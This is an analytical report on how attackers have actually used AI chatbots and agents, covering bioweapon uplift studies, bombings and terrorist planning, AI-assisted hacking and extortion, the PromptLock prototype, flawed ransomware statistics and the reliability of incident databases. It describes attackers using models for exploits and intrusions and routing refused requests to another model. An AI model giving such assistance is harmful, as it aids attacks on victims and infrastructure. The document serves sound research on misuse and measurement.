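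Others were less careful. Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, opens with the company disrupting "several potential plots". Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before publication, told the newspaper that it contained chilling examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Nothing Anthropic published establishes that, and Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Volz that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised". Military scientists also study viruses to protect soldiers from them, although Klein was right that it is worrying to find a military institute doing research to make a virus more dangerous.

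The cases also don't closely match the tests. Researchers mostly tested whether a chatbot could help a beginner recreate a known virus. The people Anthropic caught had training, colleagues and, in at least one case, probably the virus. They didn't need a chatbot to teach them laboratory technique, so the tacit knowledge objection hardly applies to them. They wanted help with reading, planning, analysis and writing, where the computer-based trials found the largest gains. If AI does contribute to a biological weapon, it may be more likely to do so by saving a state laboratory a few months than by helping a beginner, and Hong and colleagues' trial provides almost no evidence about that possibility.

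MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that people asked its model how to make dangerous pathogens. This is some sign of the less expert users the testers had in mind, though some of these people may have been curious or testing the filter. The article also reports that quite a few scientists think current precautions are enough.

### Chatbots and real bombs

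The record is much clearer for attacks with explosives and other conventional weapons. On 1 January 2025, an American special forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The soldier died and seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal acts.

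That May, a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber and injured four others. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. They also accused another man of supplying him with material for the bomb.

McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. The finding comes from Tech Against Terrorism, which studies how terrorists use the internet.

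The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has tried to count such cases. Its paper *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, and analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a part. It opens with the case of a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police alleged that the teenager had used AI in the potential planning, but released few other details.

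Eleven plots in under two years are enough to show that plots involving AI are no longer unusual, but not that AI made attacks more common or more deadly. ICCT selected plots because they involved AI, so its list cannot show whether they succeeded more often than plots without it. As chatbot use grows, more attackers will have used one, whether or not it helped.

### Did the chatbot matter?

It is hard to say that AI changed the outcome of the attacks in Las Vegas and Palm Springs. People built bombs long before chatbots, and the Las Vegas attacker, a special forces soldier, may have already known much of what he asked. Investigators would need to identify something the attacker learned from AI, could not easily have learned elsewhere, and then used. A record of questions to a chatbot is not enough by itself to establish any of this.

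The best evidence that AI can matter comes from Nigeria, where Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, studied how Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), use AI. Ingram reports in *The handler was the app* that her study rests on 57 interviews with 27 former members. The groups used tools including ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek. ADF Magazine quotes the finding that specialised units and internal training had made AI use "institutionalized". Former members said AI had helped them plan attacks and deal with weapons problems.

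An ISWAP commander asked AI how his fighters could jump the trenches around a military base on motorcycles, as people did in a film. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. By Ingram's account, they then took the base. If that is accurate, AI advice contributed to a successful attack, although the advice was evidently poor. The story relies on a former commander's memory, and the idea came from the film, so the group might have tried it without AI.

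This is close to the prediction in Subrahmanian's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) that AI "will not transform terrorism overnight" but will gradually make planning, recruitment and propaganda easier. Small improvements are immediately useful to a group with weapons, fighters and a target, but not to someone who wants to make a pathogen and has no laboratory.

In 2025, OpenAI said the information in the Las Vegas case was available without AI, much as it had said about its own biological test a year earlier. It may have been right both times that the chatbot made little difference, but, as with phishing, attackers used it anyway.

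Juelich found that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional", but some former members said the group had previously considered weapons that could cause mass casualties. She took this as a warning that terrorists might seek AI's help with chemical and biological weapons, though nothing in the published accounts shows that they have.

### Score

Conventional attacks reach the third level of the outcome scale, "AI assisted people". Several caused harm, but nobody has shown that AI's contribution caused the harm in the bombings. The capture of the base in Nigeria could reasonably be placed at the top level if one trusts the commander's account.

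Biological weapons barely reach the second level, "attempt or interest", because people have asked a chatbot how to make dangerous pathogens, the task the tests covered. These people asked for instructions, unlike those who emailed the VX researchers to ask for their molecules. Someone who requires evidence of intent before counting a question would keep the score at the first level, "no observed attempt". The virus researchers' case does not raise the score, because Anthropic does not allege misuse of their results.

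So far, the evidence gives more support to those who doubted the biological tests than to those who doubted that attackers would use chatbots at all. Those who doubted the biological tests argued that a search engine was just as good, which was reasonable in early 2024 but is now hard to defend. They also argued that laboratory work would stop a beginner. That was right about the models of mid-2025, though partly because those models gave bad advice.

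## How far can the record of incidents be trusted?

The public record is good evidence that attackers use AI, and it often shows how, but it is much weaker evidence of how common such attacks are or how fast they are growing. Most reported cases rely on a single organisation's account, and attackers who run a model on their own computers may leave no evidence for others to find. Some widely reported claims also turned out to be wrong.

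### How misuse comes to light

AI companies have the most direct evidence, because they can read what attackers asked their models to do. Anthropic, for example, could say how many hours Claude had spent on one break-in. But a company sees only how its own models are used. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that its cases "likely reflect consistent patterns of behaviour across all frontier AI models". That may well be true, but Anthropic can't confirm it from its own logs. Its September 2026 report had the same limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists seven areas of harm, all involving Anthropic's own models. A company also can't follow an attack once the attacker takes the model's output elsewhere, so it may never learn whether the malware ran or the victim paid.

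Files from an attacker's own computer can fill some of these gaps. TrendAI examined three servers that attackers had used against organisations in Japan and found tools, target lists, results, logs and command histories, according to The Hacker News. TrendAI could use these files to distinguish an attacker who had handed most of the work to agents from one who had used AI only to write scripts, but it still did not know which models they had used. The larger problem is that investigators find such servers because attackers leave them open to the internet, as happened with exploit_agent and the Cairn campaign. This evidence therefore includes few careful attackers, who may well use AI better than careless ones.

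Victims of an attack can usually see the damage but not the tools used. On 11 October 2026, hackers attacked refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. Gary Marcus wrote that AI agents may have helped. In *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, Lawson (2026) notes that Marcus's link led to a Wikipedia page that did not mention agents. Politico had reported that experts thought the hackers most likely used traditional methods on devices needlessly exposed to the internet. The Associated Press acknowledged that nobody knew whether AI was involved, but also quoted an academic who suggested that an AI laboratory's experiment might have caused the attack.

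Marcus did write "may", and evidence of AI could still emerge. But the supermarkets couldn't have told from their freezers whether an AI agent was involved, because the freezers would have warmed up in the same way if a person had tampered with them.

Police and courts can learn more than victims because they can seize a suspect's computer and read conversations with any model, including one that ran on that computer. But they need a suspect first, so this works better for a bomber in California than for a state hacker who will never enter a courtroom. Because trials are slow, courts can have examined very little of the misuse from 2026.

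### Judging from the code

Investigators without this evidence may still infer AI use from the style of the attacker's code, as Google did with the criminals' zero-day exploit of May 2026. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) lists explanatory comments, textbook formatting and an invented severity score among the signs, and says Google did not identify the model.

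The severity score is much better evidence that a language model wrote the script than the neat formatting and explanatory comments are. Programming courses teach people to format and comment code that way, so a person could easily have written a tidy script. But specialists give severity scores to known flaws, and the vendor did not yet know about this one. A criminal would have little reason to make up a score for a private script, while language models often make up plausible details.

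Even the score shows only that AI probably wrote some of the script. Someone could find a flaw by hand and then ask a model to write the exploit, and the result would look the same. Google's claim that AI also helped to find the flaw therefore needs other support. Google argued that language models are good at noticing this kind of mistake, which makes the claim plausible, but a record of a model finding the flaw would be stronger evidence.

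The method also misses cases, because an attacker can remove most of the signs by deleting the comments or asking the model for plainer code. As more programmers use AI for everyday work, more malware will show these signs whether or not AI made any difference to the attack.

### Models that nobody can watch

Open-weight models are the largest gap in the record, because their developers have no logs to search.

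In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) describe an experimental program they built at New York University that used a language model to carry out a ransomware attack. (Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment.) They tested only open models, partly because companies that run models online would have blocked the requests or suspended their accounts. A criminal has the same reason to prefer an open model. One of the models that worked with the program came from OpenAI, but it ran locally, so OpenAI would have had no record of the requests. Tom's Hardware, in *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered*, treated this lack of a record as one of the program's main advantages.

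Misuse of open models becomes known only if an attacker leaves files behind, a victim or the police find evidence, or the code contains signs of it. Claude may appear in so many well-known cases partly because Anthropic looks for misuse and publishes what it finds. *AI Hacking Incidents* names no model in 170 of its 289 cases.

Nobody knows how many cases the record misses. The recovered files help somewhat, because they show which models attackers chose regardless of which company was watching. The person who broke into Mexican government bodies used Claude and an OpenAI model, while the attacker whose agent exposed its own files mainly used DeepSeek. Many attackers evidently accept the risk of a ban to get a better or more convenient model, so the record probably misses a large share of cases but is unlikely to miss nearly all of them.

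### What the 289 reports count

Daniel Miessler, a security writer, built *AI Hacking Incidents* to find out how much attackers really use AI. It has 5 cases from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. These are counts of publications, and *AI Hacking Incidents* warns that what people noticed and wrote up "is not the same as what happened".

The totals can rise because more companies hire people to look for misuse, or because journalists become more interested in the subject. A single announcement can also raise a year's total substantially. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly disclosed five hacking groups, which make up nearly a fifth of that year's cases. Some cases are also reported months after they happen. Anthropic's report of September 2026 included cases from as far back as December 2025, so the figure for late 2026 will probably grow as investigators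 publish.

The totals also don't measure damage, because each operation counts as one case regardless of its size. The failed attempt to fool LastPass with a fake voice and the $25 million theft from Arup each count as one.

Some of the growth is probably real, though, because the kinds of attack reported also changed. AI carried out part of the work itself in none of the 2024 cases but in nearly half of those from 2026. If only attention had grown, we would expect more reports of the same kinds of attack. Journalists may prefer stories about autonomous hacking, but that preference would have had to grow very quickly to explain the whole change.

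Miessler grades 146 of the 289 cases as confirmed, but an AI company's uncorroborated statement about its own logs is enough for that grade. Only 57 of the 289 cases have two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have one, and the remaining 31 are known only through another incident database. At least 89 of the confirmed cases therefore lack a second independent publisher.

*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026), which announced the database, gives the total as 286 rather than 289, presumably because the list was still changing. Miessler wrote that the compilers had "definitely missed some and gotten some wrong". The difference of three hardly matters, because the number of missing cases is unknown and could be many times larger.

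Other databases use different definitions, so comparing totals is risky. The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) classifies the NYU program, which harmed nobody, as a hazard. The OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* classifies the criminals' zero-day as an incident and lists disruption of critical infrastructure among the harms, although by the same account Google stopped the attack. Both entries label their explanations as AI-generated. Anyone who counts entries without checking them could count a university experiment and an averted attack together with actual thefts.

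### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by three Anthropic employees, gives a better idea of ordinary misuse. They examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared the users' requests to Claude with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 matches.

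This partial list from one company, covering one year, is nearly three times as long as Miessler's list of public cases worldwide since 2023. The two lists aren't directly comparable, because one operation can use several accounts and many of the banned users may never have attacked anyone. Still, the difference suggests that most attempts to use AI for hacking never become public as separate cases.

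Most of the users Anthropic studied were preparing attacks. Its *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 67.3% used Claude to write malware, while only 6.5% used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Intrusions run by agents, which get most of the attention, were a small part of the misuse.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Their headline finding was that the share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They took this as a sign that AI was helping attackers run more sophisticated operations.

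The score does not fully support that conclusion. It adds up the threat the user poses, how much Claude contributed, and the harm that occurred or could have occurred, so an account can score highly without a known victim. Guru and colleagues chose this design to notice people who had working malware but had not yet used it. The score is a sensible way to decide whom to investigate first, but they acknowledge that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. They also note that better detection may explain part of the increase.

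Anthropic banned more than 832 accounts, but the study includes only those with enough detail to analyse, which probably excludes someone who asked two questions about malware and left. The typical account in the study used 16 techniques, which Guru and colleagues thought might once have been a sign of a well-resourced operation. But a sample chosen for its detail will naturally favour users who did a lot. This selection may also help explain why 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, since a coding agent leaves a longer record than a short chat.

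Changes in what the users did are more informative, though they were modest. Use of Claude to look for accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9%, and its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Both changes fit a shift by attackers from preparation to live attacks. Guru and colleagues also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but they base this mainly on the growing share of risky accounts, which could rise even if the number of attackers fell.

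### The ransomware that came from a university

On 27 August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PromptLock, a new type of ransomware that used a language model to write its harmful code as it ran. It had found the files on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking.

PromptLock was the program that Raz and colleagues had built at NYU. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the confusion began when the team uploaded it to VirusTotal without clearly marking it as academic work. The team contacted ESET, which corrected its announcement on 3 September. By then, the laboratory demonstration had been treated as a possible real-world case for about a week, although NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* puts the delay at two days.

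ESET was more careful than some of the coverage. It said from the start that it had not seen PromptLock used in an attack and that the program was probably a proof of concept or unfinished. Tom's Hardware still reported that hackers had found "a practical use for local AI models", a reading that ESET's own announcement encouraged by calling the threat "very real".

After the correction, ESET maintained that its findings "remain valid" because the files were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That is true of the software, which did use a language model, but misleading if "case" suggests a criminal or a victim. A researcher's working prototype shows that an attack is possible, which a paper had already shown.

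The mistake is little evidence of whether criminals were using AI for extortion, and in fact they were. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* made this point at the time, and Anthropic had just disclosed that someone had used Claude Code to help extort at least 17 organisations. The NYU program itself would not work outside a laboratory, but Raz expected real attackers to build something similar, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*.

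### Where "80% of ransomware" came from

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, contained a more serious error. It stated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a security company.

The paper's own table shows how they got the number. They had a list of 2,811 attacks and labelled eight criminal groups as users of AI. They then counted every attack by those groups:

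| Group | Attacks |
|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 |
| RansomHub | 548 |
| Akira | 314 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 |
| BlackBasta | 155 |
| Cactus | 93 |
| DragonForce | 84 |
| FunkSec | 74 |
| Total | 2,272 (80.83% of 2,811) |

The total is exact, so the 80% figure doesn't reflect a separate judgement about each attack. If a group had used AI once to draft an email, all its attacks would have counted. The result also depends heavily on how a few groups were labelled, and without LockBit the share would drop to 52%.

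Even the labels had weak support. For four of the groups, including LockBit, Siegel and colleagues cited general advisories from the American government's cybersecurity agency. For Akira they cited an article with a prediction in its title, that the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", but they were counting attacks from 2024.

As a rough comparison, Miessler's database has 32 cases of all kinds from 2023 and 2024, and only two of them name any of the eight groups in their titles. The database must be missing many real uses of AI, but it is very hard to believe that it is missing more than 2,000.

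The claim grew stronger with repetition. The body of the paper attributes the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", while its summary says AI drives them. In September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025), an article on a security news site, said that AI had powered more than 2,272 attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

Security specialists then criticized the paper and its method. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes Kevin Beaumont, who also questioned Anthropic's espionage report, calling the paper "absolutely ridiculous". Beaumont monitors many of the groups himself and said the claim about them was untrue. He also pointed out that the paper described Emotet, malware that had been gone for years, as AI-driven. Marcus Hutchins, another specialist, said he laughed at the title and even more at the method.

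MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and said it was being updated. Techzine reports that the school also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. Michael Siegel, the lead author, replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that people should find a way to measure it. Both points are reasonable, but the paper had presented the 80% figure as a measurement and included it in the title.

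### Who gains from alarm?

Companies that sell protection can benefit when people are alarmed. The clearest example of this conflict of interest is Safe Security's part in the MIT paper. ESET, another such company, ended its post about PromptLock by recommending its own threat report.

It is harder to tell whether AI companies benefit more from exaggerating misuse or from playing it down. A frightening report can make a model look powerful, which was one reason for doubting Anthropic's espionage case, but it can also worry customers and regulators. Anthropic was preparing to go public when it published its study of banned accounts in June 2026, and its summary of the study linked to that news. Investors might be impressed by a model that hackers want, or they might wonder how much it will cost in lawsuits. Companies don't always emphasize the danger. In 2024, OpenAI played down how much its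 models had helped hackers.

Victims' interests can also distort the record. A company that left a server open may prefer to blame an advanced AI attack, and one that fears for its reputation may not disclose the incident.

Motives can't settle which reports are true, so it is more useful to ask whether outsiders could check them. ESET published enough about the files for the people who wrote them to recognise their work, and Siegel and colleagues published totals that anyone could add up. Both errors came to light as a result. If Anthropic misread its logs, outsiders would be much less likely to find out. That is a reason to give extra weight to cases like the Cairn campaign, in which Reuters examined the hacker's records itself and some of the victims confirmed the break-ins.

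Critics can expose a false report because it is public, but even careful checking of reports won't reveal an attack that nobody noticed. The remaining errors in the record of individual cases are therefore probably more often missing incidents than invented ones. Statistics about the share of attacks that use AI deserve much more suspicion than reports of individual cases.

### What does silence prove?

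Miessler also keeps a list of 154 free programs that let AI agents carry out hacking tasks. Attackers have used 14 of them in known attacks. There are no known attacks involving the other 140, which could mean that no attacker wanted them or that nobody noticed their use.

The more likely a real danger would have been to produce a public case, the stronger the evidence against it when no case appears. Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a belief after new evidence, lets us calculate how strong that evidence is. The numbers below are illustrative and are not estimates for any real technology.

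Suppose someone starts at even odds, a probability of 0.5, that a certain AI capability gives attackers real help. Suppose also that if it gives no help, there will certainly be no documented case. Then:

belief after silence = (0.5 × chance of silence if the help is real) ÷ (0.5 × chance of silence if the help is real + 0.5 × 1)

The answer is very different for a common crime and a rare one:

| | Many attempts, easy to detect | Very few attempts |
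|---|---|---|
| Chance of a documented case if the help is real | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Chance of silence if the help is real | 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 | 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 |
| Multiplied by the starting belief | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48 |
| Total chance of silence | 0.025 + 0.5 = 0.525 | 0.48 + 0.5 = 0.98 |
| Belief after silence | 0.025 ÷ 0.525 ≈ 0.05 | 0.48 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.49 |

The absence of reported cases is nearly conclusive in the first column but is almost no evidence in the second, where it was likely either way. A 0.04 chance of a published case does not require unusual assumptions. It would follow from a 10% chance that anyone tried and a 40% chance that investigators then discovered the attempt, recognised AI's part in it and published the case.

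Waiting longer helps less than one might expect. If 0.04 is the chance for each year and the years are independent, ten years without a recorded incident would lower the belief only to about 0.40.

False alarms make a published report weaker evidence. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that somebody will publish a mistaken case, whether or not the help is real. With very few real attempts, a single unchecked report would raise the probability that the help is real only from 0.50 to about 0.54. So the first report of a rare kind of attack needs more checking than the hundredth report of AI phishing, even though the first one will get more attention.

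The absence of known attacks with AI-designed chemicals is closer to the second column than the first, because few people attempt chemical attacks of any kind. It is therefore weak support for the critics of that experiment, but it doesn't support the warning either. The resulting probability of 0.49 is almost exactly where the calculation started, so a much higher or lower estimate needs other evidence, such as how hard the chemicals are to make.

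## Why were some warnings followed by misuse and others not?

The clearest difference is between attacks that need only a computer and attacks that need a laboratory. Attackers went on to use AI for phishing, hacking and propaganda, much as researchers had shown they could. Nobody is publicly known to have tried to make a chemical or biological weapon in the way researchers warned about. There are several plausible reasons for this, but too little public evidence to choose between them confidently.

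### The cases side by side

The months in this table run from the demonstration's publication to the first public report of a real-world counterpart, because outsiders rarely learn when attackers began. For open cases, they run to December 2026.

| Demonstration | Published | Main doubt | First counterpart | Months | Highest level so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 writes news-like text | Feb 2019 | Hype; faking media was already easy | Covert operations using ChatGPT, May 2024 | 63 | 4: AI carried out steps itself |
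| Drug software proposes toxic molecules | Mar 2022 | Only the first step, and old poisons are enough | None | Open after 57 | 1: no observed attempt |
| GPT models write tailored phishing emails | May 2023 | Skilled people write them just as well | Charcoal Typhoon, Feb 2024 | 9 | 5: documented harm |
| Chatbots help students plan to obtain a pathogen | June 2023 | The information is online, and laboratory work stops beginners | Only questions to a chatbot | Open after 42 | 2: attempt or interest |
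| GPT-4 agent hacks test websites | Feb 2024 | No gain shown over existing tools | Chinese espionage campaign, Nov 2025 | 21 | 5: documented harm |
| GPT-4 agent exploits one-day flaws | Apr 2024 | It may have copied public exploits | APT45, May 2026 | 25 | 4: AI carried out steps itself |
| Agents take over simulated networks | June 2025 | Nobody was defending them | Extortion of 17 organisations, Aug 2025 | 2 | 5: documented harm |
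| Claude Mythos Preview finds and exploits flaws | Apr 2026 | The tests switched defences off | Criminals' zero-day, May 2026 | 1 | 4: AI carried out steps itself |

The table has no row for bombs because there is no single disputed demonstration to compare with the attacks, though attackers have asked chatbots about explosives since at least January 2025.

The Mythos score is based on a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates, described in Anthropic's September 2026 report. They used Claude models weaker than Mythos to search network equipment for unknown flaws and write exploits around the clock. One of their systems produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

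In the cases with the shortest gaps, researchers and attackers were using similar models at about the same time, so a short gap doesn't mean that attackers read a paper and copied it within weeks. The extortionist was already at work when Anthropic published the network experiment, and the criminals with the zero-day had probably started before the Mythos announcement. The gaps may be shrinking, but the recent short ones are weak evidence of this, because a demonstration from April 2026 cannot yet have a gap longer than eight months.

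The longer gaps depend on what counts as the same task. The espionage campaign of 2025 also involved writing exploits, and a looser definition that included it would shorten the gap for one-day flaws from 25 months to 19. Measuring the propaganda gap from the GPT-3 tests of 2021 would shorten it to about three years.

### How the cases were chosen

Six of the eight demonstrations have a clear counterpart in real-world misuse, but this doesn't mean three quarters of all warnings come true, because some of these cases may be famous only because of what happened later. For example, few people would remember an experiment on 15 test websites if hackers had never started using AI.

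The table also omits demonstrations that drew no published doubt. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) tested teams of agents on 14 real flaws that had not been described to them. The teams did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier agents. The paper has no row because Rohlf's two posts came out before it, although its warning came true about 23 months later. Critics may also prefer to attack weak or sensational papers, which would make the doubts in the table seem more reliable than doubts in general.

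The eight cases are also not independent. Four are about hacking, two of those come from the same laboratory, and a single improvement in coding models could have led to real-world misuse like that shown in all four.

A more complete list can give a very different impression. Attackers are known to have used only 9% of the free AI hacking programs that Miessler tracks. Those are tools rather than disputed demonstrations, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But measuring how often warnings come true would require a similarly complete list, made before the outcomes were known. Researchers could record what every misuse demonstration published in one year predicted, then check all of them three years later.

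### Which doubts held up?

The objection that a demonstration covered only one step of many has the best record, because it was central to the doubts about both open cases. But critics could have raised it about software exploits too, and there it would have been misleading. The difference is whether the likely attackers can already do the other steps. Cybercriminals knew how to choose targets and sell stolen data before they had AI, while someone who wants to poison people and has a list of molecules still lacks nearly everything else needed for an attack.

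Critics were often right that test conditions were artificial, but this criticism did little to predict whether misuse would follow. They raised it about the test websites, the simulated networks and Mythos, and all three have counterparts in real-world misuse because attackers could look for weakly defended targets.

Doubts that anyone would want to carry out the demonstrated misuse have proved only partly right. So far, nobody seems to have wanted an AI-designed nerve agent. The economic argument that most attacks aren't worth the trouble has held up less well. Anthropic uses the same reasoning as Florêncio and Herley but assumes a lower cost, arguing that autonomous agents make an attack cheaper while leaving the possible payoff about the same.

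Critics who said AI added nothing to existing tools were often addressing whether it would increase harm, but people took them to mean that attackers wouldn't use it. An attacker may use AI because it saves a few hours, even if the result is no better. As a claim about added harm, the objection still has some force. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found strong evidence that criminals and state hackers use AI, but described its effect on the overall number and severity of cyberattacks as uncertain.

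Suspicion about the motives behind a warning did not help predict whether misuse would follow, though three cases are too few to establish a rule. Critics accused OpenAI of hype over GPT-2 and Anthropic of hype over Mythos, and misuse followed both warnings. The small drug company had much less to gain from alarm, but its warning is the only one of the three with no real-world counterpart of any kind.

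### Right about the model, wrong about its successors?

This is a fair description for hacking. Rohlf wrote in February 2024 that nothing in the website results showed a significant new development "just yet", which was a sensible reading of GPT-4's performance. But Rohlf also complained in the same post that such research reinforced a "false narrative" that AI models are dangerous for cybersecurity and must be controlled. That claim was about AI models in general, and it has held up much less well.

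An assessment of one model can go out of date very quickly. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos and older Anthropic models the same 18 Firefox patches. Mythos built eight working exploits and Opus 4.8 built two. At the easier task of triggering the flaws, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded with 2, Opus 4.8 with 11 and Mythos with 14.

They also tried to exploit 21 flaws in the core of Windows, without access to the source code. Mythos took full control of the system through eight of them, at an average cost of about $2,000 each, while Opus 4.8 could not do so through any. A critic who had tested only Opus 4.8 could have correctly reported that it couldn't do this, but the finding would not have applied to Mythos, which already existed.

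The tests make the models look somewhat more capable than they are. The researchers, who published on Anthropic's site, turned off the company's safeguards. The Firefox tests used one component instead of the whole browser, and the Windows exploits only help someone who can already run code on the machine. But those conditions were the same for every model, so they don't explain the difference between Opus and Mythos.

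The description fits biology only in part. The first trials found little benefit from chatbots, and later models helped novices a great deal with computer-based problems, but nobody has shown the same for laboratory work. The description doesn't fit phishing, because GPT-4 could already write a convincing email and skeptics doubted whether that mattered. It doesn't yet fit the toxic molecules either, because Von Csefalvay's main doubts were about the steps after the software generates a molecule, and a better generator would not resolve them.

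### Rival explanations

Digital attacks are easy to repeat, and the attacker soon learns whether they worked. The hacking group that included undergraduates had its agents test exploits on copies of the target product and revise them until the exploits worked. Another criminal in Anthropic's report found a way into one AI company's systems and tried it on about thirty others in four days. Defenders can work just as fast. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes a Palo Alto Networks research system that confirmed 14,090 software flaws in two months.

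A beginner in a laboratory gets far fewer attempts. Even with AI, hardly any of the novices in the 2025 trial completed the core tasks in eight weeks.

Propaganda partly tests this explanation. It takes as little effort to repeat as phishing, but propagandists can't easily tell whether they have changed anybody's mind. It is the oldest case in the table and still has no documented harm. This suggests that quick feedback matters as well as low effort, although harm from propaganda could also be harder to document. The case of bombs shows that a physical attack can involve a chatbot too, at least when the materials and skills are within the attacker's reach.

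Another explanation is that there are many cybercriminals and very few would-be poisoners. If, for illustration, one attacker in a hundred used AI and got caught doing so, ten thousand cybercriminals would produce about 100 public cases, while ten would-be poisoners would probably produce none. The difference would then be no evidence of which task is harder.

Models may also have improved faster at writing code than at science. This helps explain why hackers took up agents in 2025 and not in 2023, but it is a weaker explanation for biology. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models already matched or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. If lack of knowledge were the main obstacle, that should have led to more biological misuse. It is less clear whether the same is true of chemistry, because researchers have tested models less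 in that field.

Safeguards may have prevented some biological misuse, but they can't explain much of the lack of reported misuse involving toxic molecules. Similar software was freely available, and a survey cited in the same report found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. The leading chatbots got stronger filters in 2025, about two years after the first tests. Filters can also divert people instead of stopping them. In Anthropic's chikungunya case, the platform that served virologists used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

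Finally, some misuse may have gone undetected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that information about states' use of AI in this area is often classified. A secret programme could therefore exist without appearing in the table. But a mass poisoning would be hard to miss, even if investigators overlooked AI's part in it. Poor detection is therefore more likely to hide preparations than attacks.

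Chemical and biological weapons require materials and skill, and few people want them. These two facts probably explain most of the difference between the warnings that were followed by misuse and those that weren't. Either could account for the lack of recorded misuse, so researchers can't tell from the current record which matters more. They could examine every known chemical or biological plot since 2022, including the failed ones, and check whether the plotters used AI. If many did and then failed at the laboratory work, materials and skill are the main obstacle. If there were hardly any plots, the shortage of attackers matters more.

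Other evidence could help test the remaining explanations. If a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models produced many more successes, the weakness of the older models was part of the reason. If safeguards are holding misuse back, attempts should increase once anyone can download a model as capable as those that companies now restrict. Court files, defectors and declassified records could show how much misuse had been hidden.

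### An official forecast

In January 2024, before any of the hacking papers in the table, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a two-year forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The forecast is unusually easy to check because it rates how much AI would help three types of attacker with five tasks. It drew on classified intelligence as well as public sources.

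| What NCSC expected by early 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks | Plausible, but nobody has isolated AI's share |
| Attackers would improve existing methods, not invent new ones | Right |
| Social engineering, such as phishing, would gain most, especially among the less skilled | Largely right about use; the size of the gain is unmeasured |
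| Advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 | Right |
| AI would help all attackers find and extract valuable data | Right |
| AI would give little or no help in moving through a victim's network | Wrong by the autumn of 2025 |
| Sophisticated uses would need expertise, resources and good training data | Partly wrong |

NCSC was most confident about the volume and impact of attacks, and that judgement is the hardest to check. NCSC (2024) wrote in its annual review that criminals were using AI to increase both, but published no measurements to support this. NCSC also wrote in the original forecast that more numerous, complex and damaging attacks "will indicate" that attackers had put AI to effective use, so such attacks would have confirmed the forecast whatever their cause.

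NCSC's clearest error was about movement inside networks, where it expected AI to give skilled attackers minimal help and novices none. In 2025, both the extortionist and the Chinese espionage group used Claude for work inside their victims' systems. Such use was still uncommon among the hackers whose accounts Anthropic banned.

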